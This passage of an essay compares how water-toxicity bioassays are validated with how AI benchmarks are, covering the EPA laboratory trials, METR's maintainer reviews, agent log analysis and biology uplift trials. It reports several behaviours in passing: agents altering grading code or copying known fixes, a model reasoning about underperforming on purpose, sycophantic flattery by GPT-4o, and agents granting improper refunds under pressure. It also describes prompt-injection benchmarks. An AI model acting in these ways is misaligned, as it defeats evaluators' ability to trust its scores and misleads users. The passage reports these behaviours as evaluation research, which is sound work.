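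Recovery was within a factor of two of the ideal 100% in six of the nine cell assays. The other three results were 35%, 236% and 1,300%. The 1,300% came from dividing by the effect of the mixture alone, which was small and erratic. In the oxidative stress assay, which gave 236%, the unspiked stream extract already had more than five times the effect of the mixture, so a small error in either the spiked or the unspiked extract would distort the difference between them. Both results probably reflect the calculation more than the extraction. For published studies of surface water, the team estimated that extraction typically loses less than 30% of the effect.

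Johnson and colleagues, however, tested the same water with and without extraction and found that the whole water was up to 50 times more toxic than the extract, probably because extraction alters or loses some contaminants, including metals and nutrients. A recovery figure applies only to the kinds of substance added, and the 579 chemicals added in the recovery experiment were all organic, so it could not have revealed losses of metals or nutrients.

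Adding culture medium to whole water dilutes it slightly, so the cells are exposed to pollutants at no more than about 90% of their original concentration. That may be enough to detect an effect in wastewater, but it is often too little for a clean river.

### Fifty-six laboratories and a lawsuit

The best-known trial of biological-effect tests across laboratories arose from a legal dispute. In the United States, discharge permits require many factories and sewage works to test their wastewater on living organisms. In these whole-effluent toxicity tests, laboratories expose small fish, water fleas, shrimp-like crustaceans or algae to the wastewater. Acute tests usually measure deaths over one to four days. Longer tests, which last up to nine days, also measure growth or reproduction.

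The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved a set of standard methods in 1995. Industry groups and others sued, including the Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies, and the Western Coalition of Arid States. In the settlement, described in *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants* (EPA, 2002), the agency agreed to run a trial across laboratories and then confirm or withdraw each method.

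Fifty-six laboratories tested more than 700 samples with 12 methods. According to EPA's outline of the study plan, the trial had to measure how closely the laboratories' results agreed, how often they completed a test successfully, and how often a test indicated toxicity in a non-toxic sample. Without the non-toxic samples, a method that indicated toxicity in every sample could have appeared perfectly consistent.

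EPA concluded that ten of the methods generally had high completion rates, did not often give false positives, and were about as precise as the chemical methods it had already approved. It withdrew the other two, including a seaweed reproduction test that it had proposed to keep a year earlier.

Even a low rate of false failures matters to a company that has to test regularly. If a test wrongly fails 5% of harmless samples, a common tolerance in statistics, a harmless factory that tests monthly has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). A regulator who treats one failure as an offence will therefore punish many harmless factories, even with a fairly good test. Requiring a repeat test before acting would greatly reduce the problem, if the errors in the two tests are independent.

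EPA's revisions to the methods suggest where such errors come from. In the reproduction test on the water flea *Ceriodaphnia dubia*, laboratories must now spread each mother's offspring evenly across the concentrations. Otherwise, one mother's weak offspring could end up in the same concentration and make the wastewater look toxic. EPA also added procedures to control drifting acidity and deal with microbes that harm young fathead minnows, and it raised the minimum number of replicates in several tests.

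The critics were not satisfied and went back to court. Their exhibits included *Interlaboratory Evaluation of Chronic WET Test Precision Using Non-Toxic Matrix Blank Samples* (Moore, 2004), a study in which 14 laboratories used EPA's own method to test 17 identical sets of samples on water fleas. The samples were non-toxic but contained the natural mix of salts found in western rivers. This was a sensible challenge because water fleas may reproduce poorly in unfamiliar water even when it contains no pollutant, and a blank made from ideal laboratory water would not reveal that.

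In *Edison Electric Institute v. EPA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the challenged methods. The decision settled that EPA could lawfully approve the tests, but the error rate still depends on which laboratory runs them. EPA researchers later calculated how often laboratories would declare a sample with barely any effect toxic in the water flea test. The rate varied substantially with how much the animals in each laboratory's control group differed from one another.

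Whether wastewater is judged toxic depends partly on the statistical method. The traditional approach treats wastewater as harmless unless the data show otherwise, so a laboratory with inconsistent results tends to miss real toxicity. A newer approach, the Test of Significant Toxicity, starts from the assumption that the wastewater is toxic, so that laboratory would instead tend to classify harmless samples as toxic. This gives laboratories a reason to become more precise, and they can reduce false alarms by testing more animals.

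The water flea test is still a problem, which suggests that agreement between laboratories in one trial does not guarantee agreement years later. SCCWRP, a public research agency for coastal waters in southern California, has since run further comparisons between laboratories, with visits and a workshop in between. The possible causes of variation it lists include diet, temperature, the health of the breeding animals, the skill of the staff and the way they analyse the data.

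### How trigger values are set

A reliable test can still be hard to interpret. Neale, Escher and colleagues point out in *Effect-Based Trigger Values are Essential for the Uptake of Effect-Based Methods* that reporter-gene assays are extremely sensitive by design, so even drinking water can produce a signal after enrichment.

To derive a trigger value for drinking water, toxicologists usually start from guideline values, the concentrations of individual chemicals that a person could safely drink for life. They multiply each guideline value by the chemical's potency relative to the reference chemical in the assay. This invented example uses three chemicals:

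| Chemical | Guideline value (ng/L) | Relative potency | Guideline value in reference equivalents (ng/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Y | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Z | 2,000 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

The simplest rule is to take the lowest result, here 0.5 ng/L, as the trigger value. Each of the three chemicals produces at least that response when it reaches its guideline value. When data are scarce, toxicologists may instead fit a statistical distribution to the results and take its 5th percentile.

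This works better for estrogenic effects than for oxidative stress, where most of the responsible chemicals are unknown. For oxidative stress, toxicologists may use their judgement to leave out weak chemicals that would distort the distribution, or to add a safety factor for the unknown chemicals.

Values for rivers are often lower than those for drinking water because fish spend their whole lives in the water and absorb chemicals by several routes, while people drink about two litres a day.

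Neale and colleagues found that most published trigger values for the same effect lie within a factor of ten of each other, which they call remarkable given the variety of methods. They still consider the remaining disagreement a serious obstacle to routine use. Only a few authorities include trigger values in their rules. California, for example, monitors recycled water for estrogenic effects and requires certain actions when the response exceeds the equivalent of 3.5 ng/L of estradiol.

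### How often is an alarm right?

Pronk, Hoondert and colleagues (2024), in *Bioassay predictive values for chemical health risks in drinking water*, asked how far a water company should trust a result above or below the trigger value. They used data from ToxCast, a US government database of chemicals tested in cell assays, to derive trigger values for 20 of the assays. Six of these were sensitive enough and had data on enough chemicals for further analysis.

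The team then simulated mixtures of one, two, five or ten chemicals chosen at random, with a total concentration between 0.01 and 10 micrograms per litre. They counted a mixture as harmful if its chemicals together reached the equivalent of a guideline value, and calculated whether each mixture's effect would exceed the trigger value.

No harmful mixture gave a result below the trigger value. Results above it, which raise an alarm, were much less informative. For single chemicals, the share of alarms that were correct rose with concentration to between 40% and 80%, depending on the assay. For mixtures of many chemicals, that share began to rise only once the total concentration passed roughly 2 to 10 micrograms per litre. Alarms are least reliable when water contains many chemicals at low concentrations, as real water sources tend to. In the Rhine, for example, the median concentration of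 a detected chemical is about 0.01 micrograms per litre.

Diverse mixtures cause more alarms because one potent chemical can dominate. Pronk and colleagues imagine five chemicals, one of them a hundred times as potent as the others. If a laboratory tests them separately, only the potent one exceeds the trigger value, so one test in five causes an alarm. If it mixes them equally, the mixture is about 20 times as potent as each of the four weak chemicals and exceeds the trigger value too, so every test of the mixture causes an alarm.

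The perfect record for results below the trigger value sounds impressive, but it follows from the way the team set up the calculation. Let G be a chemical's guideline value, C its concentration and REP its relative potency. The trigger value T is the lowest value of G × REP, and a mixture counts as harmful when the sum of C/G is at least 1. The response to the mixture is

sum of C × REP = sum of (C/G) × (G × REP)

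Since G × REP is never less than T, the response is at least T × (sum of C/G), which is at least T for a harmful mixture. The test therefore could not have missed a harmful mixture in the simulation, whatever the data.

The calculation also excludes any chemical whose guideline value is no more than a tenth of the concentration that half-activates the assay, because such a chemical probably does its harm in a way the assay doesn't measure. This rule is reasonable for setting a trigger value, but an excluded chemical could be present at a harmful concentration without activating the assay. A low result in one assay is therefore weak evidence that the water is safe to drink.

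Some of the trigger values look doubtful. For four assays of estrogenic activity, all with estradiol as the reference, the team's values ranged from 6 to 8,400 ng/L. Differences in the assays' sensitivity and in the chemicals tested can explain part of this, but a 1,400-fold range suggests that a trigger value set for one assay should not be used for another.

Pronk and colleagues propose using two thresholds. Water below the lower one, the trigger value, would need no further action. Only a response well above it, perhaps up to ten times the trigger value, would lead to a search for the cause. A larger share of searches would then find a cause. However, results between the thresholds would be uncertain, and some harmful samples in that range would not be followed up. The team suggest leaving this trade-off to regulators and note that their results still need checking against real water.

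### Behaviour is harder to standardise

A change in how an animal swims, feeds or avoids predators could greatly affect its survival, but few standard guidelines cover such behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from academic experiments, each with its own design. Regulators often struggle to use such research because its reliability is limited and its reporting is incomplete, according to Karolinska Institutet's *New OECD Guidance Document supports use of research data in regulatory assessments* (2025). The OECD has now issued advice for researchers and risk assessors.

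EthoCRED, a set of criteria by Bertram and colleagues, covers behavioural studies of toxic chemicals. It extends CRED, an older checklist for toxicity studies in general, and like CRED it separates relevance from reliability. A study is relevant if the behaviour matters for the question at hand, and reliable if the researchers ran and reported the experiment well enough to trust the result. A carefully filmed change in swimming speed might be reliable but have no known consequence for the animal. EthoCRED helps an assessor judge a single study, but a high rating can't show that another laboratory would find the same effect.

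A dispute about coral reef fish illustrates the danger. The oceans become more acidic as they absorb carbon dioxide. Several prominent papers reported that fish behaved abnormally, even swimming towards the smell of predators, when kept in water as acidic as the oceans are expected to be by the end of the century. Clark, Raby and colleagues retested this in *Ocean acidification does not impair the behaviour of coral reef fishes* (2020). They found that acidified water had negligible effects on whether fish avoided predator smells, how active they were and whether they preferred turning left or right. They also used simulated data to argue that several of the earlier results were highly improbable, because they combined very large effects with very little variation between fish.

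Munday and colleagues, who included researchers behind the original findings, replied in *Methods matter in repeating ocean acidification studies* (2020). They argued that the new experiments were not close replications because Clark and colleagues had left out key species, used fish of different ages and backgrounds, and changed the methods in ways that made an effect harder to detect.

These objections could explain why one team saw an effect and the other did not. They explain less well why the earlier data varied so improbably little. If the effect disappears when researchers change the species or the apparatus, it is a poor basis for general predictions about reef fish. The whole-effluent tests had a shared protocol, and many laboratories ran them on identical samples. Without a similar comparison between laboratories for fish behaviour, it is hard to tell whether a failed replication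 refutes the finding or only reflects a difference in method.

### Europe's side-by-side comparison

European regulators are about to compare bioassays with chemical analysis on a large scale. EU Directive 2026/805 took effect on 10 May 2026, and member states have until 21 December 2027 to write it into national law. The binding article sets the monitoring period for estrogenic substances at exactly two years, starting on 1 January 2030, although the preamble's wording is "at least two years".

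During that time, member states must take samples at least four times a year at sites where they already use conventional chemical analysis to measure the hormones estradiol, estrone and the synthetic estrogen in contraceptive pills. The European Commission has until 1 December 2027 to issue the technical specifications, and member states may start early once it has done so.

The minimum number of sites is one per country, plus one more if the country has over a million people, one for every 60,000 square kilometres and one for every five million people, with the last two figures rounded. Germany therefore needs about 25 sites and 200 samples over the two years, while Malta needs one site and eight samples. This sampling is probably enough to compare the methods across Europe as a whole, but too little to judge how well a bioassay works in every country.

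Member states may not use the bioassay results from this period to classify a river's chemical status, so a false alarm can't cause a river to fail. Within 18 months of receiving the data, the Commission must publish a comparison of the two methods and analyse whether bioassays with a trigger value could be used for screening. It must then consider setting a trigger value for estrogens when it next revises the list of pollutants. The directive's definition of good chemical status already includes staying below trigger values "where available", so it would cover an estrogen value. If the bioassays prove robust and accurate enough, they could replace substance-by-substance monitoring at many sites.

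The comparison will be hardest to interpret where the methods disagree. If a bioassay responds at a site where chemists find none of the three hormones, the bioassay may be wrong, the hormones may be present below the chemists' detection limit, or the water may contain another estrogen. Treating the chemical result as the truth would count all three cases as false positives, although the bioassay correctly detected an estrogen in the last two. Laboratories would need more sensitive chemical methods or effect-directed analysis to tell the cases apart, and the directive's provisions on the comparison do not require either.

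## What do benchmarks miss about an AI system?

Toxicologists can calculate how much of a water sample's effect is due to the chemicals they tested for, but AI evaluators have no such calculation for benchmarks. To find out what a benchmark misses, they have to compare its scores with broader evidence about the same system, such as an expert's review of its work or a full record of what it did.

### How behaviour becomes a score

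SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source projects. As Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the procedure, the model receives the problem description and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. Software then runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The score is the share of tasks in which the patch passes both sets of tests.

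Benchmarks miss work whose results software can't check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this favours tidy problems over the messiness of real work, so benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Results also depend heavily on the kind of work, so a high score on one kind can be a poor guide to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an estimated 46% success rate for the company's agents on internal research tasks that take people two to four hours. In a breakdown by type of task, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models.

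Safety benchmarks are similarly biased towards what is easy to specify. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test only for known risks, using triggers the designers chose in advance.

The scoring rule then discards most of what happened during the task. In the same review, 166 benchmarks mainly or only counted passes and failures, and just 36 distinguished between levels of harm. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error can get the same score of zero as one that fails because it deleted a whole branch of the project's code, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*.

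An average score also hides how consistently an agent solves each task. If one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, and another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, both average 50%. But over five runs of a randomly chosen task, the first agent has a 50% chance of succeeding every time, and the second has about a 3% chance. This difference matters to a company that wants a reliable agent.

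An average over several kinds of harm also ignores how often each kind comes up. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, 0.05% contained self-harm requests and 5.93% contained requests for sexual content. The expected exposure is therefore about 1 in 100,000 for self-harm and 9 in 1,000 for sexual content, which is about 800 times as high, although the two refusal rates are fairly similar. (The paper prints 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's.

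### Passing the tests without fixing the problem

To tell apart coding agents that pass the same tests, one by repairing the bug and the other by writing special code for each failing check, Cherep and colleagues propose an additional measurement B. Evaluators compute it from the agent's actions, such as its edits. It should satisfy

φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B)

Whenever two agents differ in the property that matters, B should differ too, even if their benchmark scores are equal. This condition is demanding because it must hold for every such pair. The example is invented, so it shows that equal scores can mislead but not how often they do.

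METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three real software projects used in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They decided whether they would accept it into the project and gave a reason for each rejection.

METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, which served as something close to a positive control. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so their judgements are noisy. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed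 the tests.

Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, which a company might not mind much. In other cases, the patch passed every test but broke other code or did not solve the reported problem. Cherep and colleagues' argument implies that such failures will occur, although an honest mistake can also pass a test. So their argument holds up on this example, at least for these models.

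The agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, so the comparison disadvantages the agents in this respect. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and suggests that better instructions might close much of it. METR also found weak evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the automated scores. This difference largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time, so it is unclear whether the gap was growing.

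This is METR's most recent comparison of the two methods, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may well be different for current models. In an earlier and smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff checked one agent's work on 18 tasks for working code, adequate tests, documentation, formatting and general quality. Those tasks were much larger than the ones in the later study, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines compared with about 17. The agent's code often worked but was not ready to use.

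### What the logs show

Evaluators can spot a bad solution by reviewing finished code, but many agents leave only a changed database or a satisfied customer to inspect. In those cases, evaluators need the log, which records the agent's instructions, actions, tool results and final answer.

Cherep and colleagues give an example from customer service. One agent asks questions and works out a solution, while another immediately offers a full refund. Both customers report being satisfied, but the second agent may encourage people to complain for money.

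Kirgis and colleagues partly tested this with τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and must follow a written policy. They used logs from 13 models. The score, pass^5, is the probability that a model succeeds in all five attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same. On 13 tasks, the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the policy. A language model then searched the logs for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Both models are old, and the exact ratio is uncertain because the comparison rests on only 65 conversations per model, if each attempted every task five times.

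In the invented example both agents succeed, but in τ-Bench an improper refund should normally count as a failure. The two models presumably failed on different tasks, which can't be seen from the average score. A separate score for resisting pressure would solve this particular problem. Cherep and colleagues respond to such proposals that somebody must first have identified the property to score. This is a good reason to read logs before designing the next benchmark.

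Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to find errors in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. The official answer contradicted the policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models must therefore have averaged under 2% on the faulty tasks, so half of the benchmark was measuring almost nothing. Because the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every model failed, they were more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

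A benchmark score can overstate an agent's ability. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found a fix in the project's later history, looked up solutions on blogs or altered the code that graded them. Each of these would have inflated the score, and someone looking only at the final result might not have noticed.

Long tasks produce logs with more text than people can read, so evaluators use language models as judges, and those judges can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task. They recommend checking the judge's labels against human ones on logs that were not used to write the judge's instructions. How accurate the judge must be depends on the purpose. If evaluators want to know whether an agent ever deletes a database, they can check by hand each log the judge flags, so the judge mainly needs to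 avoid missing cases. To estimate how often something happens, they have to limit both missed cases and false alarms.

### Four safety benchmarks, four rankings

If safety benchmarks measured one underlying quality, they should rank models in a similar order. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models and four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether an agent resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target.

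Here are the results for four of the models. A higher percentage means less safe behaviour.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Li and colleagues summarised the agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, we add up each model's ranks across the benchmarks. If the benchmarks agree, the totals are far apart, because the same model always comes first and the same one last. If they disagree, the totals are close together. Without ties, the formula is

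W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. W is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when all the totals are equal.

The result was W = 0.10, with p = 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce a W at least this high about 94% of the time. The average W for m random rankings is 1/m, or 0.25 for four, so these benchmarks agreed slightly less than we would expect by chance. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings.

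The study is small, which weakens this finding. Only 11 models had results on all four benchmarks. Ten of them tied at 0% on InjecAgent, and one of 50 attacks succeeded against the eleventh, Grok, so InjecAgent barely helped rank the models. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 scored between 4% and 20% on 50 requests. GPT-5.4's 4% is compatible with a true rate between 1% and 13%, so much of the order among these ten could be due to chance.

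The benchmarks also cover three different risks, and there is no reason to expect a model that refuses harmful requests to resist hidden instructions as well. A low W is a problem for anyone who uses one benchmark to measure safety in general, but not for someone who uses AgentHarm to measure compliance with harmful requests.

The disagreement between the two injection benchmarks is more worrying, because they are meant to measure the same thing. Every AgentDojo attack succeeded against three leading models, but no InjecAgent attack did. Li and colleagues believe the AgentDojo result reflects real vulnerability in capable models that follow all instructions, and they note that most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces rank the models similarly. But a scoring fault, such as a reversed scale, would affect every workplace and produce equally consistent rankings. Someone should read the logs before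 drawing conclusions about the models from scores this extreme.

### The model and the product

Most evaluators send questions to a model through an API, the interface that programmers use. The public mostly uses an app, where the company adds its own instructions, filters and tools. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, checked how much this difference matters for ChatGPT. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. They put each question to GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and through the ChatGPT website, with and without web search on each, and ran every combination three times, for 4,812 responses in total.

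| Test | Web search | API accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The differences in accuracy between the API and the website were small, and on BBQ they could be due to chance. Turning on web search had a larger effect. It lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by up to 8 percentage points, and changed whether the API or the website scored higher on SafetyBench. An evaluator who tested the API without search would have overestimated the accuracy of the product with search.

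Individual answers varied more than the averages. For up to 21% of the questions, the three runs under identical conditions did not all give the same answer. The API and the website disagreed 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as repeated answers from the less consistent of the two. Most of the variation is therefore ordinary randomness, and the interface adds a modest amount. The sources differed most. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a typical question appeared in both the API's and the website's answers.

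Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get around it by asking again. Their data offer little support for this, because the model declined to answer only six times in the study. The researchers also used ChatGPT without logging in, so the study can't show how saved memories or personal settings change the answers. Those effects could easily be larger than the differences they measured.

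### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, a few days later, in the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

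Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, its usual safety tests, and an A/B test in which a small share of users received the new version. The automated results generally looked good, and those users seemed to like the model. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

Expert testers had also talked to the model. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

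The A/B test is the most instructive part because it tested the whole system, with real people using the real product, and also missed the problem. It measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. The testers had no fixed measure and came closer to identifying the problem, but their impression was too imprecise to outweigh a favourable statistic.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its early explanation, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This resembles the eight weak estrogens that had a clear effect only as a mixture, except that OpenAI did test the finished combination, but not for sycophancy.

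OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let problems with behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. Once users had identified the problem, the company could write a targeted test for it, much as chemists could measure 6PPD-quinone once they knew it was killing the salmon. The promise to act on qualitative warnings is harder to keep, because testers often have vague misgivings about a new model and most of these probably come to nothing. The accounts of what happened inside the company come from OpenAI itself.

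### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are cheap to run. METR needed four paid experts to review 296 patches, while software can test thousands for little more than the cost of computing. This makes it practical to test every new version of a model, including minor updates that would never justify a long human review.

Benchmarks are also repeatable, so this year's model can be compared with last year's on the same tasks and scoring rule. Human standards drift, and METR warns that maintainers may change what they accept as agents write more of their code. Even an imperfect benchmark can track progress if its errors stay roughly constant. Different teams can also inspect the same tasks. After finishing their work, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that another team had already found many of the same faults in τ-Bench Airline.

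Cherep and colleagues accept that benchmarks work well when the score identifies the property of interest. This is often true of narrow skills. For example, the share of correct answers measures nearly everything we want to know about whether a model can multiply two large numbers.

A low benchmark score can be more informative than a high one. If a model cannot carry out the individual steps of a dangerous task, it is unlikely to carry out the whole task. But a model that can do each step may still fail to combine them, and a high score on biology questions does not show that the model would help people achieve more in a laboratory. Evaluators can therefore use a cheap benchmark to decide which models need a more expensive test.

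A low score rules out a capability only if a system with that capability would have scored well. On the original τ-Bench Airline, a competent agent would have failed many of the faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also cite models that lost points because of missing tools, overly strict grading or refusals, and one that reasoned about deliberately answering questions wrongly to avoid looking too capable. Evaluators can guard against faulty tasks, missing tools and overly strict grading by having skilled people attempt the tasks with the same tools, as a positive control, but this does not help with a model that underperforms on purpose.

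## Do benchmark scores predict what people can do with an AI system?

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties, according to a post by Luca Righetti for METR (2026). People worried about biological weapons care more about whether a beginner with o3 can do laboratory work that was previously out of reach, which the test didn't measure because o3 took it alone. Righetti and others therefore ran an uplift trial in which beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory with or without AI. AI made no clear difference to how many finished. But a study from the same month, February 2026, found that much the same models more than tripled beginners' accuracy on biology tasks at a computer.

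### How an uplift trial works

If people chose whether to use AI, the most able or motivated might choose it more often, and it would be hard to tell how much of their success was due to the AI. Random assignment prevents this by letting chance alone decide who is in which group.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. All took a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The random numbers came from a public source at times the team had registered beforehand, so nobody could keep redrawing to get more favourable groups.

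The second group was the control group, whose results estimate what the first group would have achieved without AI. Its members could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not ask anyone for help. The team blocked their access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people later reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

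Researchers also need to fix the outcomes in advance, or they could measure many things and report whichever gave the most striking result. Hong and colleagues registered one main outcome, completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. After the study ended, they lowered the success threshold for virus production fivefold, because the limited supplies they had given participants made the original threshold unrealistic. They made this change before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one.

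Scorers should not know which group produced the results. Participants submitted their samples under a code, and two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected them. The team mixed samples from both groups before assessing them. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which could have affected their effort or confidence.

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept them in their original groups and counted them as not completing the study. Dropping them could have biased the comparison if, for example, AI had helped struggling participants keep going.

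### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with the equipment they needed but no instructions on how to do the tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

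The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. In percentage points, the interval runs from 9.9 worse with AI to 6.9 better.

The results for individual tasks differed greatly from what the team had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates.

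| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Result, internet only | Result, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group also did slightly better at using a pipette accurately (82% against 78%) and measuring RNA (10% against 7%). None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). But the team did not adjust for the number of comparisons, and with this many, a result just below the 0.05 threshold is not very surprising.

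Finishing a task is a coarse measure when so few people finish, so Hong and colleagues also divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the control group. Anyone who gets far into a task also counts as a success at every earlier step, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. A statistical model that treats each person's furthest step as a single result gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

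The team also set a halfway milestone for each of the four tasks before the trial. In growing cells, 75% of the AI group reached it, compared with 65% of the control group. In measuring RNA, 18% of the AI group and 9% of the control group did. In virus production, 13% of each group did.

After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this sort by 1.42. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Across the whole trial, a modest benefit seems most likely, although the evidence for it comes mainly from analyses other than the main one.

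### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict, before the results were known, how many participants would complete all three core tasks. They asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | With AI |
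|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated the gain in percentage points. Their median forecasts imply an improvement of 15 points, while the trial's interval ends at 6.9. But the same forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial does not rule out. The virologists overestimated beginners the most, yet their forecasts imply a ratio of only 1.3, the closest of the three rows to the pooled estimates, though this may be luck because there were only 17 virologists.

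Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

### The same models at a computer

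In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners tasks from eight biology-related benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. AI users did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a virology design task in which both groups received the key research paper, so they had much less of the searching that AI might have helped with left to do.

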